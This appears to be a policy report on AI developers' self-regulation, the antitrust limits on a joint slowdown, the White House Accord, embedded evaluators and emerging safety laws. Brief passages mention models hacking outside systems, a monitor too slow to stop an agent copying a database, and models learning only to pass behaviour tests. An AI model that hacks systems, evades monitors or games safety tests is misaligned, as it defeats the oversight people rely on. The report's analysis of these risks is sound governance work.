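AI developers' joint promises resemble Responsible Care in the 1990s much more than they resemble INPO or FINRA. Tuck School of Business ranks a way to punish companies that break the rules as the most important condition for successful self-regulation, followed by impartial checks. AI developers have made some progress on checks but very little on punishment.

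Covering every developer seems to matter more than keeping the group small. Having few frontier developers does help, since the Frontier Model Forum's six members could easily have their chief executives meet to compare inspection results, as nuclear operators do. But INPO includes every American nuclear operator, while several capable AI developers have neither joined the Forum nor signed up to the Seoul commitments. FINRA copes with thousands of firms because the law requires them to join.

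AI companies also share less of the blame for one another's accidents than chemical or nuclear companies do. Nash observes that industries with codes mostly sell materials to other businesses, so the public sees the companies as a group. Drug companies sell products that people know and value, and they saw no need for a code. AI companies are closer to drug companies in this respect. Millions of people use ChatGPT or Claude and know them by name, so a scandal at OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic, although a disaster large enough to bring new laws would hurt both companies.

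Even when companies are strongly blamed for one another's failures, they may not respond by becoming safer. King and Lenox argue that chemical companies were protecting their common reputation, which they could improve through publicity as well as through cleaner factories. AI developers face the same temptation, because announcing new principles costs less than delaying a model and may reassure the public just as well.

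The AI industry has moved furthest on inspection, with the White House Accord's external auditors and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. What the inspectors examine will matter as much as whether they are given access. Responsible Care's outside reviewers checked that a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. An AI auditor who confirms only that a company has a safety framework would make the same mistake.

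Researchers could judge Responsible Care because the law required both members and non-members to report the same types of emissions. No comparable public record covers AI developers' failed safety tests, near misses and security breaches. Without one, a company that looks hard for problems and publishes them may seem more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look.

A broker expelled from its self-regulatory body loses much of its business. A company removed from the Frontier Model Forum would probably lose little beyond access to the other members' warnings, and that loss is unlikely to outweigh the gain from breaking the rules. An AI pact would need a stronger deterrent, such as large customers buying only from members in good standing.

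The safety grades of the Seoul signatories do not clearly show that AI pacts are more likely to attract the worst companies. But xAI and Mistral remain signatories despite failing grades, so the Seoul pact does not keep careless companies out.

AI companies do answer to a government regulator, in a limited sense. The American government acted quickly in the case of Claude Fable 5, but it relied on export controls, which exist for other purposes, and on a warning from Amazon. The NRC, by contrast, has permanent inspectors at nuclear plants and can judge for itself whether a plant is safe. A regulator that depends on companies' reports would struggle to tell a serious flaw from one that a rival had exaggerated.

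Foreign competition makes AI harder to regulate than nuclear power or brokerage. An American nuclear plant that closes for repairs doesn't lose its customers to a reactor in China, and a foreign broker that wants to serve Americans generally has to register in the United States, but anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Still, foreign competition can sometimes give companies a reason to adopt a code. Nash reports that American textile makers created their code partly to distinguish their goods from cheaper imports. An AI safety label could attract buyers in the same way if hospitals and banks were willing to pay more for a model that independent inspectors had tested.

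The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to deal with. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1989 but did not require outside certification until 2005. INPO can visit every two years because a reactor changes little between visits. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time, and a model can do damage while it is still being tested. Inspectors would need to be present while a company trains and tests its models, with the authority to report a danger without waiting for the next inspection.

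## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Chemical makers and nuclear operators agreed on how to run their plants safely, not on producing less. An agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly would be much closer to a limit on production, which American antitrust law treats far more harshly than a safety code. Most of the cooperation between AI developers so far is probably legal, but the joint slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 might not be.

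### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a slowdown, explains that the Supreme Court applies this only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw many ordinary business contracts.

A plaintiff first has to show that there was an agreement. An understanding between two competitors is enough, even without a written contract. A company that slows down on its own doesn't break section 1, because it hasn't agreed to anything with anyone. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written the most detailed analysis of how these rules apply to AI developers. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he adds that courts do not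 treat it as an agreement when a few large companies merely watch and follow one another.

If there was an agreement, the court has to decide how closely to examine it. Courts condemn some kinds "per se", meaning without asking whether the companies had a good reason, because judges assume that such agreements almost always harm customers. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output (make or sell less).

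Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Suppose two AI companies build a shared test for dangerous abilities. They save money and can offer customers a better-tested product. A court would weigh these benefits against any loss of competition, for example if the companies had also agreed not to develop better tests separately.

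Courts don't automatically condemn every agreement to limit output. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because sports teams can't hold a contest without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since they already sell models without such an agreement. They might do better to argue that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them without a closer look.

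The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and customers can sue too. A customer who wins receives treble damages, or three times the actual loss. If an illegal agreement cost each of a million subscribers $20, the companies would owe them $60 million. Even if the federal government promised not to sue, the companies would still risk lawsuits from states and customers.

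### Whether safety counts as a justification

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so companies could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous.

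Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. Harm to people who aren't customers does little to distinguish AI from engineering, since most people who drive over a bridge didn't hire its engineer either. The scale of the harm is a better argument, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether a judge accepted it.

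A company can still use safety in its defense under the rule of reason if cooperation makes its product better. For example, a hospital may prefer a model that several companies have tested. The company can then argue that cooperation gives customers something they want, rather than that rivals must stop competing.

European Union law has a similar ban with a more explicit exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Companies can defend an agreement if it contributes to progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements in advance, but generally not those that limit output.

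The European Commission punishes agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would have a more defensible purpose, but developers would still have to meet all the conditions of the exception.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing threat information carries the least legal risk. The Department of Justice and the FTC issued a reassuring policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information in 2014, and in 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. The exemption doesn't clearly cover a warning that a model can help someone make a biological virus. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in extending it to other AI safety research but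 would prefer that Congress write a new one.

The legal risk rises when a warning includes business plans. Suppose Google tells Anthropic about a jailbreak and adds that it won't release its next model until March. Anthropic now knows it can delay its own model or charge more without losing customers to Google before then. Google could have given the warning without the date. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement largely avoids this problem because it does not cover ordinary product plans.

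**Common test methods** are also fairly safe under antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to contracts for joint research, including experiments and testing. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover jointly designed attacks on models and shared measures of how well models resist them, though an informal arrangement without a contract might not qualify.

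The act does not protect agreements that restrict a product's distribution. Two companies could agree on how to measure a model's ability to write malicious software, but the act would not protect a further agreement to withhold every model that scored above 60%. Testing unreleased models is also riskier than testing public ones, because the tester may learn when a rival's product is coming. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025.

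**A joint promise not to release a model** is much riskier. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one such scheme in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume only after studying the danger, adding precautions and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The table gives Felstead's view of four versions of the scheme.

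| Version | What makes a company stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying it |
| Voluntary pause | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all the companies use | Uncertain, with an argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, because a court may condemn it outright |

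The auditor does not fully solve the problem. Suppose Anthropic's model fails a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, and the auditor tells OpenAI to stop work on a similar model, even though OpenAI may have better safeguards. OpenAI's customers then lose a product because of Anthropic's failure, much as they would if the two companies had signed a contract with each other.

A well-designed pause is also easier to prove in court. To hold, a pause needs a clear trigger, notice to rivals, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also establish that there was an agreement and what its terms were.

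The Seoul commitments probably carry less legal risk. Companies promised to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce, but each sets its own thresholds, and none has to stop because a rival's model is dangerous. This freedom makes the commitments easier to defend in court, though it also weakens them as a safety measure.

OpenAI's old Charter promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it is harder to defend. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance. Felstead thinks the arrangement might then count as an agreement to restrict output, depending on its terms.

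**An agreed limit on the pace of development** carries the most legal risk, because it could delay even a model that had passed every safety test. If companies agreed to cap the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to build better AI, a court could compare this to oil companies agreeing to pump less. Holland & Knight consider it unlikely that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court saw as a bare restriction on output. They contrast it with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, which would be easier to defend but would not oblige anyone to slow down.

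### From the staff statement to the lawsuit

Employees of leading AI companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). American courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together, so the petition by itself carried little legal risk.

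Amodei went further on 12 September. In the second step of his plan, "Democratic Coordination", AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He did not propose to halt training, but argued that even one or two extra years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used that time to make models behave as intended.

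He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government could mediate between the companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Such a waiver might let companies discuss a slowdown but not protect them if they agreed to one.

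Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei's proposals the same day. Two days later, according to Stan, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, Chris Lehane of OpenAI disclosed that the company had spent weeks working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

On 18 September, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) sued the companies in a federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs live in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable, and they seek treble damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

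The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented the danger, and they even accept that AI development needs to slow for safety. They object to rivals arranging this privately, which they say "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", Tom's Hardware reported. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their central argument, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, is that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

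The complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Stan reports that it also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct might be illegal and went ahead anyway. The request is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cautious company may ask for a waiver for something that is already legal.

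An agreement will probably be the hardest thing for the plaintiffs to prove. A company can support an idea in public without promising to carry it out, and the statements quoted in press reports do not specify how much any company would slow down, or for how long. Altman also said he welcomed a federal framework, which is a request to the government rather than a promise to a rival. But if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs may obtain internal documents about the weeks of private talks that Lehane described.

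The announced delays also leave it unclear whether the companies had a pact. Anthropic's six-week delay is consistent with one, but OpenAI had paused some training in August, before Amodei published his essay, and had its own reasons to do so after the Hugging Face breach. No ruling in the case was publicly known by early December 2026.

### The dispute over an exemption

In mid-September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to solve the problem through Congress. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The exemption would go well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. The headline suggests that the administration suspected the companies of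 trying to keep out new competitors.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he was giving his personal opinion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

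Their suspicion is reasonable, because the leading developers could profit from slowing down together even if the danger were imaginary. None would lose customers to the others, and each could spend less on computing power. An exemption would therefore need an outsider to check that the danger was real and that the restraint ended once the danger had passed.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, rejected any exemption on 30 September. "No to them colluding any further," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants companies to be liable for harm done by AI agents they design recklessly. Liability gives each company its own reason to be careful and requires no agreement with a rival. But it is a weaker deterrent when the damages from a catastrophe would exceed what the company could pay.

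Other critics think the companies don't need an exemption. Antitrust experts cited by The Indian Express said that existing law already allows cooperation to prevent catastrophic risks, and several pointed to the authorities' earlier statement on cybersecurity. Lehane also thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

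These critics are probably right about warnings and shared tests, which companies have carried out without a new law, but they are much less convincing about a binding slowdown. The subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, before the companies had announced any joint limit, so a lawyer could reasonably advise against signing one.

Companies can still use legal fear as an excuse for not cooperating. A company can describe a planned agreement to the Department of Justice and ask for a "business review", in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. Felstead found no legal barrier to such a request, but no leading AI developer appeared to have made one when he wrote in 2025. He suggests they may fear that the department would decline to answer and leave them more uncertain. Even so, a company that blames antitrust law for not cooperating would be more believable if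 it had asked for a review.

### Narrower remedies

Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies. Across his three articles he suggests several narrower measures:

- Congress could amend the 1993 research act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, through a transparent process with a time limit and a right of review.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about the risks of frontier models, as it did for cyber threats.
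- The Department of Justice and the FTC could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.
- The department could invite AI developers to request business reviews.

The Law Reform Institute's May 2025 draft of the information exemption would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model's risks. The institute also proposed letting federal authorities seek a court order to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

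New guidelines would replace a set from 2000 that the authorities withdrew in December 2024. The old guidelines presumed that some cooperation was lawful, for example when the partners together held no more than 20% of the market. This presumption would probably not have helped the largest AI developers. Felstead reports that by June 2026 the authorities had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and that several submissions asked them to protect AI safety work. Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may favour clearer guidance even though he distrusts an exemption.

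Neither guidelines nor a business review would stop customers from suing. A law that required developers to stop at a specified danger level would protect the developers better, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies would need no waiver to obey it, and it could bind Meta, whose chief executive had rejected a joint slowdown.

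### What the White House Accord's meetings protect

The accord's clause on regular meetings to develop industry standards probably does not make the signatories immune from antitrust law. The accord has no legal force, and a president cannot exempt companies from a statute by encouraging them to cooperate. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval would not have made the companies' scheme immune.

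The president can, however, approve voluntary agreements with industry for national defence under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, and companies have a defence against antitrust claims for actions they take to carry out those agreements. Felstead mentions the section as a possible route for AI safety work. There is no sign that the administration used it for the accord.

The 1993 research act could cover joint development of tests if the companies signed a contract for it, but it would not cover an agreement about when to release models.

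The president's support makes federal authorities less likely to sue over the meetings themselves. States and customers could still sue, and if several companies later delayed their models at the same time, regular meetings could help them argue that the companies had agreed to do so. The companies could reduce this risk by keeping release dates off the agenda, publishing a record of each meeting and inviting smaller developers such as Cohere.

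## Auditors, a standards body and legal penalties

Antitrust law leaves AI developers much freer to let outsiders check their work than to slow down together. In the autumn of 2026, the leading American developers promised to allow such checks. By then, the European Union and several American states had begun turning earlier promises into legal duties.

### The White House Accord

The American Presidency Project, a university archive, holds the text of the accord, which is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the people who signed with President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

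Besides Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella, the attendees who did not sign included Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times. The missing signatures of Amazon and Microsoft matter most, because both companies train their own models and signed in Seoul. Their reasons for not signing this time are unclear.

On 3 December, the six companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for each of the four layers of control. In October, Trump had announced the task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). It had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The table combines the accord's text with the dates CNA reported.

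| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
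| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reviewers' reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It includes training, which fills part of the gap that the summer's break-ins exposed in earlier promises. The rule against hacking is plainly a response to those break-ins.

Nearly all the deadlines are for setting something up. A company can meet the deadline for auditing by hiring an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor has examined anything. The board committee is supposed to review compliance a month later, when it will have very little to review.

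None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline or ignoring a bad report.

The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose a company designs a monitor to raise an alarm within an hour whenever an AI agent connects to an unknown server. If tests show that it always does so, the auditor will find that the control is operating as intended, even though an agent could copy a customer database in ten minutes. An auditor who could also judge whether an hour was fast enough would be much more useful.

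The board committee may be the best idea in the accord, because it lets bad news reach directors without going through the executives who want to release a model. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that had received those warnings directly might have acted on them. But the people who appoint directors can limit their independence. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who displease him.

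The people involved disagree about what the accord amounts to. Trump called it "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Embedded evaluators stay at a company and can notice things that nobody thought to show them, whereas an ordinary auditor may visit for a few weeks and see what the company has prepared. In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators three jobs: checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess how its models behave during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

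OpenAI has made a similar promise, but Anthropic has published more detail about its terms, so its arrangement is easier to judge.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with access like an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six team members have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

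The six cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough to a risk. The six also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees.

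CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** they receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** they have access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

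METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, the non-profit that built the virology test described earlier, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

The right to publish was the hardest part to negotiate. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared published findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them. It now cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices, and can redact only within narrow categories agreed in advance.

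Redactions could still seriously weaken an auditor's report. Suppose METR concludes that a model is more dangerous than Anthropic has reported, and its best evidence is a chart of how quickly the model learned during training. Anthropic can reasonably call the chart a trade secret. METR may then publish its conclusion and say that the redaction weakened its case, but readers cannot check the conclusion. They have to decide whether to trust METR, which makes its independence more important.

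### Who pays the evaluators, and whether they are independent

METR says it is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI do give it free access to models and credits for running them (METR's *Featured Research*). This support has monetary value, but an evaluator can hardly test a model without using it.

The arrangement with Accenture is different. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments.

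More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, it should not have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds. Accenture probably fails the second condition, since it has business with Anthropic that a harsh report on Claude would make harder. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it.

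Accenture also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the team doing the work may depend on a contract of this size.

METR is more financially independent, but critics object to its personal ties. Sacks has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standard for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

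This is a fair objection, and METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties. But few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked at the same companies or know people who work there. A government hiring its own inspectors would face the same shortage. Having several evaluators from different backgrounds is a better response to these ties than having none.

Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot shut out its supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a critical report, but it cannot delay a model's release. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with banks is imperfect.

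A team of six is also very small. If Anthropic released a major model every two months, the team would have about twelve person-months for each one, and that time must cover the model's training, its tests, any incidents and the written report.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI is premature. Auditors usually compare a claim with an accepted standard, but no such standard exists for this risk. Companies also do not make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model that scores well on a test of good behaviour may only have learned to pass the test. More staff and legal powers would not solve these problems. Cotra thinks outside checks are valuable, but she wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself so that many researchers can argue about what it means.

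An auditor can already confirm that a monitor was switched on, that a test ran for six weeks rather than one, or that only certain employees could reach a model's weights. An auditor's opinion on whether a model would try to escape human control should carry less weight, however independent the auditor is, because that is a research question.

In October METR proposed terms that would help with both kinds of work. Developers would allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on an evaluator's access. Private interviews may be the most valuable of these, because the staff who ran a test know which results surprised them but may not say so in front of a manager.

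### The planned Standards Authority

If every company chooses its own auditor and its own tests, customers can't easily compare the results. A shared standards body could fix this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July 2026, and in September The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set one up, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

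Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The working group considered several well-known people for chief executive, but no appointment is known.

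Certification could be the most useful of these tasks. If the authority refused to certify auditors who earned large sums from the companies they audited, Anthropic would have to change its arrangement with Accenture before Accenture's reports could count towards the standard. But this would require the authority to rule against one of its founders.

The comparison with FINRA overstates the authority's power. FINRA can expel a broker from most of its business because federal law backs it. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without that oversight, a developer that disliked the authority's standards could ignore them or leave. Nobody has said what the authority could do in response.

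The standards body's scope is also uncertain. Its three planned founders make most of the best-known American models, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not part of the reported plan. A standard for reporting incidents is much less useful if the least careful developers do not follow it.

Reports disagree about whether the authority has launched. In September, the three companies hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027. None of them appears to have announced an opening by 5 December 2026, so it is safest to treat the authority as a plan. The auditors that companies must hire by 31 December will almost certainly start work without its certification.

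### When a broken promise is deceptive

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. It must generally show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC already acts against companies that make unsupported claims about AI. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests, the tool was 53% accurate. The FTC ordered the company to stop making such claims without evidence.

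An older case shows how a promise to follow a voluntary industry code can contribute to legal charges. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place certain tracking cookies on their devices by default. It had also told the public that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose members promise to follow a code on disclosing how they collect data. In 2012, the FTC charged that Google had placed the cookies anyway and that these statements were misleading. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law.

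The FTC could fine Google because the company was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. A company that deceives consumers for the first time usually gets an order and pays a penalty only if it breaks that order. The threat of a fine is therefore weaker for a developer that is not already under an order.

In a case about AI safety, the FTC would also have to distinguish false statements from broken promises. If a developer announces that an independent auditor has approved its controls when the auditor found them inadequate, the statement is false, and a hospital might well have relied on it. But if the developer sincerely promises to hire an auditor by 31 December and hires one in March, the promise is not deceptive merely because it was kept late. The same is true of a promise that is never kept. The FTC would need evidence that the company never meant to keep its promise,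 or went on advertising it after giving up.

The accord may help show that safety claims matter to buyers. Its signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers confidence that the technology works as intended, so a company that signed it would struggle to argue that customers did not care about such claims.

The FTC can more easily prove that a company misled people about a promise when the promise is specific. This protects the public only if companies keep making specific promises, and the risk of a lawsuit gives them another reason to stop.

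### The European code

The European Union took a more direct route with its AI Act, which has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law describes these duties briefly, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to fulfil them.

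Companies must obey the law whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies. One that refuses has to convince the European Commission in some other way, and may face more questions.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In the third, a developer promises to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, to report on each model's risks, and to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The developer can skip the outside evaluation in some cases, for example if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A developer must report some cyberattacks involving its model, or the theft of the model's weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved.

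Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first signatories.

Meta's refusal to sign mattered less than a refusal in Seoul would have, because the AI Act binds Meta anyway. Mistral's signature may matter more. Mistral ignored the Seoul deadline for a safety framework without penalty, but the European rules require it to have one for any model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

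Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

### How publishing a safety framework became a legal duty

Publishing a safety framework began as voluntary company policy and later became a legal requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by the end of 2023, and the Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to publish theirs. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made publication compulsory for the largest developers from January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

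| Text | What changed |
|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies promise to publish a framework, with no penalty |
| EU code, 2025 | A regulator receives the framework |
| California's SB 53, 2026 | The company must publish its framework and follow it, or risk a fine |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2027 | Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days |
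| Illinois's SB 315, 2027 | An independent auditor must check large developers every year from 2028 |

The California law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Much of what it must cover was also in the Seoul commitments, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, measures to reduce the risk, security for unreleased weights, and the use of outside assessors. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

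The requirement that companies comply with their frameworks makes the biggest difference. In Seoul, companies promised to publish a framework, but outsiders could only complain if they ignored it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, and the attorney general does not have to show that any consumer relied on them. Retaliation against employees who report certain serious dangers is illegal.

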